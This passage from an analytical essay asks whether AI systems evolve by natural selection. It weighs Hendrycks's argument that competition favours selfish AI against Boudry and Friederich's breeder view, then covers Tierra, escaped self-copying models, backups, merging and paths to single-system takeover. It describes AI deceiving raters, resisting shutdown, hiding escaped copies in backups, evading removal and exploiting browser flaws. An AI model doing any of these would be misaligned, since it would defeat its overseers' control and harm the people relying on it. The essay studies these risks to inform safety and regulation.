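The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed in 2009 that natural selection is a matter of degree. Lewontin's conditions set a minimum, and a population that meets them can be anything from a clear ("paradigmatic") case to a marginal one. He placed populations in a "Darwinian space" whose dimensions are the properties that make selection more or less powerful. One dimension is how accurately offspring inherit their parents' traits. Another is how much success depends on an individual's own traits rather than on luck and circumstances.

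Slime moulds are a marginal case of Darwinian evolution because they have no clear divide between generations and little separation between cells that reproduce and cells that don't. Empires are another, since they can grow at each other's expense without producing clear offspring. Boudry and Friederich add that evolution becomes less Darwinian as more traits pass horizontally and as intelligent agents direct more of the process.

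On these measures, present AI models differ from Lenski's bacteria as follows.

| Property | Lenski's bacteria | Present AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | Accurate, with a few errors | Exact for copies, looser for retrained versions |
| Source of new variants | Small random mutations | Mostly deliberate changes, some of them very large |
| Number of parents | One | Often several, through merging, distillation and shared methods |
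| Reasons for success | Mainly the cell's own traits | The model's abilities, but also its owner's money, chips and customers |
| Control of copying | The cell itself | Usually the owner or user |

A model can gain hardware because its owner signed a good contract with a chip supplier, or because an app offers it by default. These advantages increase its share of hardware as much as skill would, but they aren't passed on through its weights. If another company trained a new version from the same weights, that version would not inherit the contract.

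Most animals separate the cells that can pass on genes, such as eggs and sperm, from the rest of the body. Bacteria don't, but AI models have a similar separation. An instance of a model is like the rest of the body, because what it learns in a conversation doesn't change the weights from which the next instance starts. The separation breaks down when a developer trains the model on records of those conversations. Experience from earlier instances then passes to later ones, as the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck wrongly thought happened between generations of animals.

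Boudry and Friederich give most weight to who controls selection. They compare present AI to domesticated animals, because people decide which systems to develop, copy and discard. Domestication still meets Lewontin's conditions of variation, inheritance and unequal numbers of offspring, but the breeder decides which traits are favoured. By this standard, even house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. Müller and colleagues make a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where success depends on open competition.

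Boudry disagrees with Müller and colleagues about whether the development of models with public weights resembles breeding. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues say that so many people copy and modify these models that the process "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that thousands of independent breeders also produced the dog breeds, without any central plan. His reply is convincing as long as a person makes each choice, but it would fail if models began to copy themselves and pay for their own hardware. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They accept that evolution didn't produce this behaviour, but point out that the behaviour could allow evolution outside human control to begin.

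Today's AI models are therefore a marginal case of Darwinian evolution, mainly because people direct the changes and traits pass freely between lineages. Automatic copying would make them a clearer case, while more sharing of traits and more deliberate design would make them a weaker one. This doesn't settle whether selection, however Darwinian it is, would produce selfish systems.

### Persistence without descent

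Some AI systems may not belong to a population of parents and offspring. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, the evolutionary biologist Rainey (2026) describes AI systems with "persistence without descent". Such a system keeps running, gathers information from its users and improves when its developer retrains it, but never produces independent offspring. Rainey says current language models broadly fit this description.

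It fits a service such as ChatGPT better than it fits a set of weights. Customers keep using the same service while OpenAI replaces the model behind it. Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, on the other hand, exist side by side, and anyone can train new versions of either, which looks much more like descent.

Natural selection changes the mix of variants in a population, so a single system that changes over time isn't evolving by natural selection, however much it improves. *The evolution of Gaia(s)* makes this point about Earth's biosphere, which has no other biospheres to compete with. Selection could still operate among a system's parts, such as the different models or prompts inside one AI service.

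Persistent systems can undergo a weak form of selection without reproducing if some last longer than others. Suppose half of 1,000 AI services have a 10% chance of closing each year and the other half have a 5% chance. After twenty years, about 61 of the fragile services and 179 of the durable ones remain, so the durable services have grown from 50% of the total to about 75%.

Biologists disagree about whether differences in survival alone count as natural selection. *Survivability Is More Fundamental Than Evolvability* argues that they do if one lineage survives and another dies out, however many offspring either has. *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* quotes Godfrey-Smith's opinion that selection without reproduction is "a pale analogue of the Darwinian process", but gives some reason to accept it as Darwinian. The main weakness of survival alone is that it only removes things.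 *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis* points out that without copying and new mutations, variation can only fall.

AI services partly escape this limit because their developers keep changing them, which creates new variation in systems that never reproduce. Backups weaken the limit further because a closed service can reopen. But if nobody copies a successful service, each improvement stays in that one system. Copying would let the improvement spread to thousands of descendants, each of which could then be improved further.

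### What is being selected

So far we have treated model lineages as the competing units, but people also copy, change and discard several other things. The choice of unit matters because a change that helps one can harm another.

Prompts, the written instructions for how a model should behave, may be the clearest case of selection acting on something other than the model itself. A prompt is a few kilobytes long, anyone can edit it, and a company can test hundreds of versions in a day without changing the model's weights. The Brighter Side of News mentions Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt, two systems that improve prompts through repeated variation and selection. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes evolving prompts in a simulated market using Claude Sonnet 4.6. In such a process, the instructions evolve and the model is part of their environment.

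Developers also select the weights and the methods that produce them. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who argues that selection in AI development acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures" and not on whole systems that are trying to survive. Selection can favor a training method without favoring the model that first used it. The model might be retired within a year while the method spreads to every company in the industry. Adapters could spread in the same way. If developers added one popular adapter to a hundred competing models, it would stay in use no matter which model won.

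A persona, or character, can outlast both prompts and weights. Anthropic retires old versions of Claude but trains new models to have a similar character. Most models in the identity experiments identified with their character, but the unit of selection depends on what people copy and keep, not on what models identify with. Developers copy personas less exactly than files, because they have to recreate the character each time they train a new model.

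Companies compete too. A successful company may grow, and others may imitate it, but it seldom reproduces by creating a new company that closely resembles it. Rainey argues that AI could change this. If a company's routines, knowledge and ways of making decisions were all stored in software, its owners could copy the software to a new place, hire new people and create a close descendant. Market competition could then select among combinations of people and AI systems. Rainey expects such companies to choose, train and keep employees according to how well they comply with the AI's routines.

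Selection can act on small and large units at the same time and push them in opposite directions. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) reports an experiment with two strains of bacteria that were identical except that one glowed red and the other green. Researchers put a mixture of the two in each of 60 small wells. Every two days they discarded 30 of these communities and used each of the others to start two new ones. When they chose the survivors at random, the green strain took over everywhere because it grew faster. When they kept the communities closest to an equal mixture, both strains were still present after 35 rounds.

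The same conflict could arise between prompts and companies. Suppose two companies each run 100 AI agents, some with a careful prompt and some with a fast one. Within each company, managers copy the fast prompt 10% more often because it finishes more tasks. But customers prefer careful work, so the company where more agents use the careful prompt grows to 150 agents while the other shrinks to 90.

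| | Careful agents before | Careful agents after |
|---|---|---|
| Company A | 80 of 100 (80%) | 118 of 150 (79%) |
| Company B | 20 of 100 (20%) | 17 of 90 (19%) |
| Both together | 100 of 200 (50%) | 135 of 240 (56%) |

The careful prompt becomes less common inside both companies but more common overall, because the company that uses it most is growing. This can continue only while the companies differ. If they copied each other's prompts until both had the same mixture, customers would have no reason to prefer either company, and the fast prompt would spread in both.

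## Whether competition among AI systems favours selfish ones

Competition favours the AI systems that gain the most copies, users and hardware. These may be the most helpful systems, but a system can also spread by flattering its users, hiding its mistakes or becoming hard to switch off. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition will probably make the most influential systems selfish. Boudry and Friederich replied that the outcome depends on who chooses which systems to copy. The dispute continued in 2026 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*.

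### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks starts from the claims that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and that it may become a dominant force in AI development. If both are true, selfish systems will outcompete unselfish ones even if some developers build the unselfish kind.

By selfishness he means behaviour, intentional or not, that spreads a system's own information, such as its weights or code, at the expense of others. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite of cattle, makes an infected ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it. The fluke doesn't plan this, but flukes that do it leave more offspring. Likewise, an AI system that puts people out of work can be selfish even if it has no concept of a person. This broad definition makes it easier to establish that competition favours selfish systems, but it also makes that conclusion less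 alarming, because many labour-saving programs would count as selfish. The more worrying claim, that competition favours deception and the pursuit of power, needs further support.

Hendrycks argues that AI will meet all three of Lewontin's conditions. Systems will vary because armies, companies and private users want different things from them and will set different limits. One company might tell its agents not to break the law, while another might tell them only to avoid getting caught. New systems will also inherit traits from earlier ones, even when developers train a model from scratch, because developers reuse data and methods that worked before.

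Finally, some systems will spread more than others. Accuracy and a low price help, but so does merely seeming useful. If a company needs to drop one of two equally good systems, it will probably keep the one whose removal would disrupt its daily operations.

These conditions show that selection will occur, but not what it will favour. For that, Hendrycks relies on the idea that less scrupulous agents have more options. An agent that is willing to break the law when nobody is looking can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and also take illegal shortcuts. But this is an advantage only if the agent is unlikely to get caught or the penalties are small.

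Hendrycks also cites the history of AI. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Developers have since switched to systems that learn for themselves. These perform better, but nobody fully understands them. This is evidence that competition can make AI less transparent, but not that it makes AI selfish.

### Whether kinship or reciprocity would protect people

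Natural selection can also produce cooperation, so Hendrycks considers whether the mechanisms behind it would protect people from AI systems. One mechanism is reciprocity, in which an animal helps another that is likely to return the favour. Hendrycks expects this to protect people only while they have something to offer. People rarely cooperate with ravens, because ravens can do little for them. AI systems far more capable than us might likewise gain from cooperating with each other but not with us.

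Hendrycks thinks kinship would make things worse, since it favours helping relatives and people are more closely related to cows than to any AI system. He notes that we wouldn't want AI systems to treat us as we treat cows. Selection between groups has a similar drawback. Chimpanzees cooperate within their own troop but attack other troops, and a group of AI systems would have no reason to include people who added nothing to it.

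Another hope is that very intelligent systems would work out what is right and do it. Hendrycks says this assumes that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for people, and that AI systems would act on them. He considers it reckless to bet humanity's future on all three being true.

His argument about reciprocity underestimates what people can offer. Someone who owns a data centre has a lot to offer an AI system, however much more intelligent the system is. Reciprocity would fail once AI systems controlled their own chips and electricity, so its failure can't explain how they would gain that control.

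Kinship doesn't imply that AI systems would unite against people. Models trained separately by two companies may share very little, so kinship would favour loyalty within a lineage and rivalry between lineages. Even within a lineage, experiments suggest that copies of present models cooperate mainly because they expect each other to make the same choice.

### Selection by breeders

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions. They object that Hendrycks uses these broad conditions to show that selection will occur, then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, where nobody chooses which individuals reproduce.

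Breeders selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and people often kill dogs that attack someone, or stop them from breeding. As a result, the least aggressive dogs in these breeds leave the most offspring. AI developers can similarly discard models that show signs of deceit or power-seeking.

Whether domesticated AI systems are safe depends on what the breeder wants. People bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for their ability to kill while keeping full control over which ones it copied. Boudry and Friederich therefore warn against equating "domesticated" with "safe".

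Hendrycks anticipated part of this reply in an appendix, where he argues that competition limits what breeders can choose. A company that selects against selfishness may end up with a less competitive product, and a rival can win by being less careful. Once customers depend on a system, it may also be too late to replace it. On this view, competition determines people's choices, and nearly all commercial AI development already amounts to natural selection.

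Boudry and Friederich answer that competition has made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete fiercely, but passengers care about safety and regulators enforce standards. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the resulting settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear energy became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy produced, although critics had predicted that competition would erode its safety.

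They concede that AI will be harder to regulate than nuclear reactors. Engineers know the main ways a reactor can fail, such as a loss of coolant, while AI has many more uses and possible failures. Engineers also understand reactors much better than they understand AI models.

Aviation also differs from AI in that plane crashes are widely reported, while a user may never discover that a chatbot's answer was wrong. Suppose two versions of a model differ only in how they respond when they lack an answer. One responds "I don't know" and scores 0. The other makes up an answer, which scores 1 if it fools the rater and −1 if the rater catches it. Making up answers raises the model's average score if raters catch fewer than half of them. If the developer increases the penalty to 4 points, making up answers raises the average only if raters catch fewer than 20%.

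The developer in this example is like a breeder who wants honesty but may select for bluffing, because raters reward what they can see. Hendrycks tells a story about a dog in Paris that was given a steak in 1908 for rescuing a child from the Seine. The dog kept rescuing children for steaks until people realised that it was pushing the children into the river.

Boudry and Friederich also consider systems that hide their selfishness to avoid removal. Such a system must already be selfish, so hiding can't explain where the selfishness came from. For natural selection to explain it, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without the developers ever responding effectively. The bluffing example suggests how one form of deception could start without prior selfishness, but a habit of making up answers is far from a drive to survive or dominate.

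Boudry and Friederich's reassurance applies only while people or other intelligent agents control selection. If AI systems reproduced without supervision and competed for computing power and money over many generations, the two philosophers would expect them to seek dominance and resist being switched off. They suggest that such a contest could start by accident or be set up deliberately. They also think highly intelligent systems might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. That would make Hendrycks's mechanism less relevant but wouldn't necessarily make the systems safe.

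### The exchange in PNAS

The April 2026 paper by Müller and colleagues, which separates breeder scenarios from ecosystem scenarios with open competition, warns that breeders could lose control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains why AI may differ from farm animals. Farmers can breed cows for better milk without making them better at escaping, but AI developers select for intelligence, which could help a system deceive them. The summary adds that manipulation doesn't require intelligence, since even the rabies virus manipulates the mammals it infects.

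Selection also continues after a model's release. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues say a company may select for docility while other businesses select for engagement and criminals select for skill in attacks. Later selection could therefore bring back traits the developer had removed.

Boudry replies that people have selected chess programs for strength for decades, and the programs now far surpass grandmasters without being any harder to control. He also denies that selection for engagement is blind. He compares it to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be addictive, where the harm came from the companies' pursuit of profit.

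The chess example shows that skill alone doesn't create a desire to escape, but it is weak evidence about systems that can write software and operate other computers. The cigarette comparison is useful mainly for choosing a remedy, since a government can regulate a company that is breeding harmful AI. Whether the selection was blind makes little difference to the people harmed.

Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a version of Boudry's essay published in May, mentions another route to selfish behaviour. According to the "instrumental convergence" argument, an intelligent system would try to survive because survival helps with almost any goal. This wouldn't require a history of selection, so it could happen even if a breeder had full control. Boudry considers the argument weak and thinks evolution is a better-established source of selfishness, but his reply about breeders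 doesn't address it.

In July, PNAS published a short commentary by Boudry and an answer from Müller and colleagues, who argue that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its behaviour, which may not reveal rare but catastrophic failures. For example, if a model fails disastrously once in a million tasks, a test of 100,000 tasks has a 90% chance of missing the problem. They also invoke the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. Because the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, they want regulation now.

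Boudry responded in a further essay that breeders have nearly always judged by outward traits, since they bred dogs for millennia without understanding genetics. He also pointed out that precaution can do harm, as when opposition to nuclear energy led to more deaths from fossil-fuel pollution.

His comparison with dogs leaves out how copying multiplies a rare fault. A dog with a hidden flaw may bite one person, but every copy of a model has the same fault. If the model fails once in a million tasks and its copies handle ten million tasks a day, they will fail about ten times a day.

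Boudry also argues that today's models don't deceive in the way animals do. A moth whose wings fool predators leaves more offspring, so the genes for those wings spread. A language model gets no such benefit from fooling a user, and Boudry sees its apparent deception as an imitation of human text. His argument is less convincing if developers train later versions on users' ratings. Answers that fooled users into rating them highly would then influence the next model, so deception could spread even though no individual model benefited.

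Both sides distinguish controlled breeding from blind evolution and think that evolution outside human control would be dangerous. Boudry also supports a ban on releasing AI agents that copy themselves. They disagree about how close such evolution is. Müller and colleagues point to recent tests in which AI models copied themselves without human help, while Boudry points out that people still decide which systems to keep.

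Part of this disagreement is about words, such as whether thousands of independent users count as breeders. Whether more capable models are harder to control is an empirical question. Boudry cites Will Rinehart's observation that newer models do better on tests of alignment, which measure how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend. This supports Boudry's side unless the models recognise the tests and behave better than usual during them. Another empirical question is whether escaped copies could find enough hardware to keep multiplying while people tried to remove them.

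Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, say that regulators need measurable thresholds to tell when an AI system has become capable of evolving. They would assess five properties:

- whether it can copy itself or start new instances;
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions;
- whether it can produce variants, for example by rewriting itself or merging models;
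- whether rewards, customers or attempts to remove it favour some variants over others;
- whether it has access to outside resources such as web browsers, cloud computers or robots.

This covers the whole system, including its tools and surroundings. A very capable model that can't start new instances may be less able to evolve than a weaker one that can. Rana and Singh would also forbid systems from acquiring cloud computers or deploying themselves without supervision, and would require shutdown tests.

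These prohibitions are clear but don't include a numerical threshold. A threshold could be based on the average number of lasting copies that each copy makes before someone removes it. If the average is 0.9, a population of 1,000 copies shrinks to about 350 in ten generations, and if it is 1.1, the population grows to about 2,600. Researchers could estimate this average in an isolated network, although a real network would have different defences.

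### What evolved in Tierra

The best-known example of an ecosystem scenario is Tierra, a simulated computer in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. The biologist Thomas Ray started it with a single program of 80 instructions that only copied itself (Ray 1991, *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*). The memory had room for 60,000 instructions. When it was about 80% full, a "reaper" began removing programs, usually the oldest and those that made the most errors.

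The simulation typically altered one random bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so roughly one in every 12 to 31 copies of the original program contained an error. It also altered bits elsewhere in memory at a lower rate. Ray did not choose which programs survived or reward them for doing anything useful.

Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of the simulation. In one case, a single altered bit made a program treat the start of its copying code as its own end, so it measured its length as 45 instructions instead of 80 and produced offspring without any copying code. These offspring could still reproduce because Tierra let programs run their neighbours' code, though not overwrite it. They didn't damage their hosts directly, but they competed with them for memory and processing time.

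Some programs then evolved resistance. When Ray put a parasite between two resistant programs of 79 instructions, the parasite reproduced a little and then died out. The same parasite survived indefinitely with the original program. Later, other parasites evolved that could get around the resistance.

Programs that exploited the parasites evolved too. When a parasite tried to use such a program's copying code, the program took over the parasite's processing time to copy itself. This drove the parasites to extinction and left communities of closely related programs. Some of these evolved to depend on each other for copying, until cheats appeared and exploited them.

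Tierra shows that exploitation can evolve quickly in designed software even if nobody intends it and no program is intelligent. Selection can also produce cooperation, especially among relatives, though it may not last. But programs in Ray's world could succeed only by being copied. People normally copy a commercial AI system because someone finds it useful, and copying it requires expensive hardware.

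Ray also designed Tierra's programming language so that programs would often survive random changes. Almost any random change breaks a program in ordinary machine code, which is partly why he thought ordinary computer viruses and worms were unlikely to evolve. For safety, he ran Tierra on a simulated computer, so its programs couldn't run directly on a real one.

### Escaped copies and computer worms

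Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, have been spreading since the 1980s. Boudry points out that they have not taken over the internet, even though it has billions of machines to attack. An entire industry works to stop them, and neither side has won permanently. He expects a similar arms race with escaped AI systems, in which obedient AI would help the defenders. An escaped system would also have to steal computing power from owners who wanted to use it for something else.

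The need for hardware is his best point. A worm can hide on an ordinary computer, but a copy of Kimi K3 needs an expensive server, whose owner would probably notice if someone else were using it. Smaller models could hide more easily but would be less capable.

The history of worms shows that defenders can cope with self-copying software that people improve, but it is much weaker evidence about software that could improve itself. Although Boudry describes worms as constantly mutating, he and Friederich write in a paper that most computer viruses have no source of variation. Some viruses can disguise their code, but people usually write the important improvements. AI systems may also tolerate change better than machine code does, since developers can often retrain a model or edit its prompt without breaking it.

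Müller and colleagues warn that imperfect attempts to remove an evolving system would favour variants that can avoid removal, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Suppose a million copies have escaped, and 100 of them have a heritable ability to hide. Each attempt removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the evasive ones. If the survivors of the first attempt multiply back to a million, with both kinds growing equally fast, about 5,000 of them will be evasive.

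| Removal attempts | Evasive copies as a share of survivors |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 20% |
| 3 | 93% |

If the million copies were identical, the survivors would only have been lucky, perhaps because their machines were offline, and would be no harder to remove next time. Exact copying therefore helps the defenders, because a method that works on one copy should work on the others. Hendrycks similarly argues that a lineage might do better by producing slightly different offspring, so that an opponent couldn't exploit the same weakness in all of them.

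Boudry adds that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and that viruses often become less deadly over time. This is a reason to doubt that selection would favour destroying humanity, but people could still suffer severe harm, because a successful parasite can keep its host alive while using much of the host's resources.

### What backup and merging add

Backups give AI developers more control than most breeders have. An early example is Tierra, which saved interesting programs to disk so that Ray could use them in later experiments, according to the University of Delaware Messenger. Each program's record included its immediate ancestor, so Ray could reconstruct the whole family tree. He could also decide whether to bring back a saved program after the reaper had eliminated it.

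An AI developer can use backups to catch gradual changes. Suppose each new version of a model gives misleading answers 0.2 percentage points more often than the last, and the developer's tests can detect only differences of at least one point. The tests would find no difference between one version and the next, but they would show a two-point difference from a backup ten versions older, which the developer could then restore. Such comparisons make it harder for selfishness to build up unnoticed, as long as the tests measure the right behaviour.

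The developer could also restore a version for the wrong reasons. Hendrycks expects people to become attached to charming AI systems and object to deleting them, which would help those systems persist. OpenAI temporarily brought back GPT-4o, which fits this pattern but doesn't show that the model was trying to survive.

A developer can control which versions are restored only if it holds all the copies. Rana and Singh want developers to be able to revoke dangerous variants, but Moonshot can't revoke downloaded copies of Kimi K3. Even if it found a serious fault, others could keep running the model, retrain it or restore it years later. A thief with stolen weights could do the same with a closed model. Someone would still be choosing which version to run, so selection wouldn't automatically be blind, but the original developer could no longer remove a dangerous lineage from the population.

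Backups could even help an escaped system return. Suppose it hides a copy of itself in a company's files on Monday, and the company backs up those files on Tuesday before finding the copy on Wednesday. Restoring Tuesday's backup would bring the copy back, so the company would need a backup from before the intrusion.

Merging can spread unselfish traits as well as selfish ones. A developer can combine a capable model with a related model that is more cooperative, then test the result and discard it if it behaves badly. But the developer can also import a trait it didn't know about. If 1% of the public model versions available for merging have a hidden fault, a developer that combines 20 of them at random has an 18% chance of including at least one faulty version. The merge might weaken the fault or preserve it.

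In Tierra, parasites had a similar effect. They copied code inaccurately and moved pieces of it between programs, which caused large changes even without random mutations. Rana and Singh propose that developers of high-impact systems keep records of model merges, along with prompts, memories and tools. A developer that found a fault in one model could then trace the others that might have inherited it. The records would be incomplete if an earlier owner had merged in another model without disclosing it.

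## Whether one system becomes more likely to take over

Selection needs at least two competitors, and copying and merging might eventually leave only one. An AI system that could run on any server, trust its own copies and absorb its rivals would have advantages that no army or company has ever had. The argument that these advantages lead to a takeover by a single system has four premises:

1. A lead compounds, because the best system can fill all available hardware with copies.
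2. The copies stay united, however many there are.
3. The leader absorbs its rivals or beats them.
4. The winner lasts.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If each had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be only 24%.

### Whether a lead compounds

A company that develops the best AI system can run a copy on every server it can buy or rent, whereas the world's best engineer can't be copied. Estimates of how many workers those copies would provide vary widely. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the figure at about 7 million in October 2025, counting only work that AI could already do. A different calculation, which started from the computing power of the human brain, gave around 100,000. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper bound of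 nearly 2 billion AI agents worldwide in the near future, if they all run on cheap models.

Better software also lets the same hardware do more work. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched OpenAI's earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task, so the same budget covers nearly seven times as many tasks.

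If the copies work on AI research, they can improve the next version, which can then improve the one after it. Whether this turns a small lead into a large one depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Suppose a system's research ability, A, grows at the rate

c × A^r

where c sets the overall speed and r describes the returns to ability. If r is below 1, returns diminish, so doubling a system's ability less than doubles its rate of progress. Let c be 0.1 per month, and suppose a leader starts with twice its rival's ability.

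| Returns | Leader's ability relative to its rival's after 12 months | After 60 months | How long the rival takes to reach the leader's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing (r = 0.5) | 1.6 times | 1.2 times | 8.3 months |
| Proportional (r = 1) | 2 times | 2 times | 6.9 months |
| Increasing (r = 1.5) | 14 times | No limit | 5.9 months |

In each row, the rival stays the same number of months behind. With diminishing returns, the delay matters less and less. With increasing returns, the leader's ability grows without limit after about 14 months, when its rival is still less than six months behind. Real progress would reach some physical limit first, but the contest might already be over by then.

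Millidge doubts that self-improvement will run away, and so in effect predicts the outcome in the first row. Evidence from recent models doesn't settle whether that prediction is right. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher on Epoch's index of general ability than the trend among earlier reasoning models predicted. AI's growing contribution to AI research might explain this, but they caution that it is a single data point.

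The formula also leaves out hardware. Some forecasters imagine a company that trains an AI researcher on a large group of servers and then runs millions of copies of it on the same machines. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* objects that this would leave no servers to train the next generation. According to the article, a laboratory is more likely to use about 60% of its computing power to serve customers. A leader with 100,000 servers would then have 40,000 for research. The more of these it used for copies that devise experiments, the fewer it would have to run the experiments.

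Filling today's hardware would also not keep a system ahead for long. Luke Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total has grown about 3.3-fold each year since 2022. At that rate, a system that occupied every existing server but none of the new ones would have 30% of the total after a year and 9% after two. To stay ahead, it would have to keep getting new chips, and demand for them still exceeds supply despite a recent glut of some rented servers, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026).

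Money could help a leader do this. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing fourfold a year, while OpenAI's grows threefold. If two companies started with equal spending and grew at those rates, the faster-growing one would spend twice as much as the other after 2.4 years. But growth this fast can't last, because three more years of it would take Anthropic from about $40 billion a year to $2.6 trillion.

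Hardware could still become much more concentrated. 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, a chart from a Chinese financial news site, presents industry analyst Dylan Patel's forecast that Anthropic and OpenAI will control most of the world's available AI computing power by 2028. He expects them to take half of all new capacity by the end of 2027. Because new chips do three to five times as much work per watt, that half would provide more computing power than everything built earlier. Even if he is right, control would be split between two rival companies.

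### How far ahead the leaders are

In late 2026 the leading developers were close in capability. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 169 on Epoch's index, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an Epoch estimate that eight points correspond to about four months of progress, so Google was perhaps six weeks behind.

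Anthropic then moved ahead with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 at its release on November 9. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November 17, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes these as the top two models on the index.

Whether Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra leads depends on the test. Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 first overall but GPT-6.2 Astra first in scientific research by agents, building 3D scenes and robotics. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra first on a set of tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, although it did badly at software engineering. Hong gave both models work from Epoch's own office, and neither met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A system would need a very wide range of skills to take over, and no current model leads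 in all of them.

Models with public weights were further behind, though still only by months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open model's score on a common index and found the date when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. Barry made a similar comparison for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

| Model with public weights | What the test measured | Date of comparison | How far behind the best closed models |
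|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | General ability | December 3 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo (United States) | General ability | December 3 | 177 days |
| GLM-5.3 (China) | Cybersecurity | October | 6–7 months |

Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and the gap then grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared. Raschka found gaps at release of 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. These gaps don't widen steadily over time. But even a constant gap wouldn't prove that returns to ability are diminishing, since the formula above predicts a constant delay in all three cases.

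Mozilla has found signs that open models are catching up with closed ones. It measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, which doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. The current gap is about 4.4 months, so open models would catch up in less than a year if both trends continued. That seems optimistic because part of the open models' progress comes from distilling closed ones, and a developer has less to learn from a closed model as its own model gets closer to it.

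All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A company whose internal system was improving rapidly could stop selling access to its best versions, and the measured gap would shrink while the real gap grew.

### Whether the copies stay united

A leading system that runs on millions of servers needs its copies to keep pursuing the same aims. Copies whose goals aren't about themselves have good reason to cooperate, and the leading system can limit drift by restarting copies from a saved state. But it has to be able to reach them, which becomes harder with distance.

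Millidge has considered how far apart the parts of a single mind could be. Light in an optical fibre takes about a tenth of a second to travel halfway round the Earth. An instance that produces 100 tokens per second writes about 20 while its message travels to the other side of the planet and the reply comes back. If the system surrounded the sun with machines at the Earth's distance, light would take about 17 minutes to cross from one side to the other, and the instance would write 100,000 tokens in that time. A copy near Alpha Centauri, the closest star system to ours, would wait nearly nine years for an answer.

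Copies in different star systems would have to act independently, and Millidge expects some of them to diverge. A system that foresaw this might not send them, because it would be creating future rivals. How far one system could spread would therefore depend on how well it could make distant copies keep its goals. This limit does little to prevent a takeover on Earth, where communication delays are too short to matter for most decisions.

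A flaw that every copy shares is a more immediate threat. As with backups, adding copies doesn't protect against it. One reported weakness in Claude Fable 5's safeguards took every copy out of public use for nineteen days.

The leader could reduce the risk that all its copies fail together by also running a second system with different weights, which might not have the same flaw. But a separately trained system might also have different goals, so the leader would again need to supervise a subordinate that might try to replace it.

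Copies do have the advantage that one repair can fix them all, but each copy remains vulnerable until the repair reaches it. Bogaart and colleagues describe experiments in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model studied security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but that hadn't yet reached users, and worked out from each fix how to exploit the flaw it repaired. Firefox has more than 200 million users, so one such attack could work on many machines. A leading AI system that updated its copies gradually would give its opponents a similar opportunity, but updating them all at once would risk a faulty update disabling every copy.

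### Four competitors and one majority

Millidge describes how mergers could lead to further mergers. Once a group of merged minds is large enough, a system outside it may do better by joining than by staying separate. Each new member makes the group more powerful, which gives the next system a stronger reason to join. This might continue until only one mind remained, and Millidge doubts that the world would ever leave that state.

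He also says it might not happen, because a system can be stronger than any other and still be weaker than all the others together. Suppose a leader has 40% of the world's computing power, each of its three rivals has 20%, and whoever has more than half can impose its will. The three rivals would have 60% if they combined, but so would the leader if it absorbed just one of them.

| Who combines | Resulting shares |
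|---|---|
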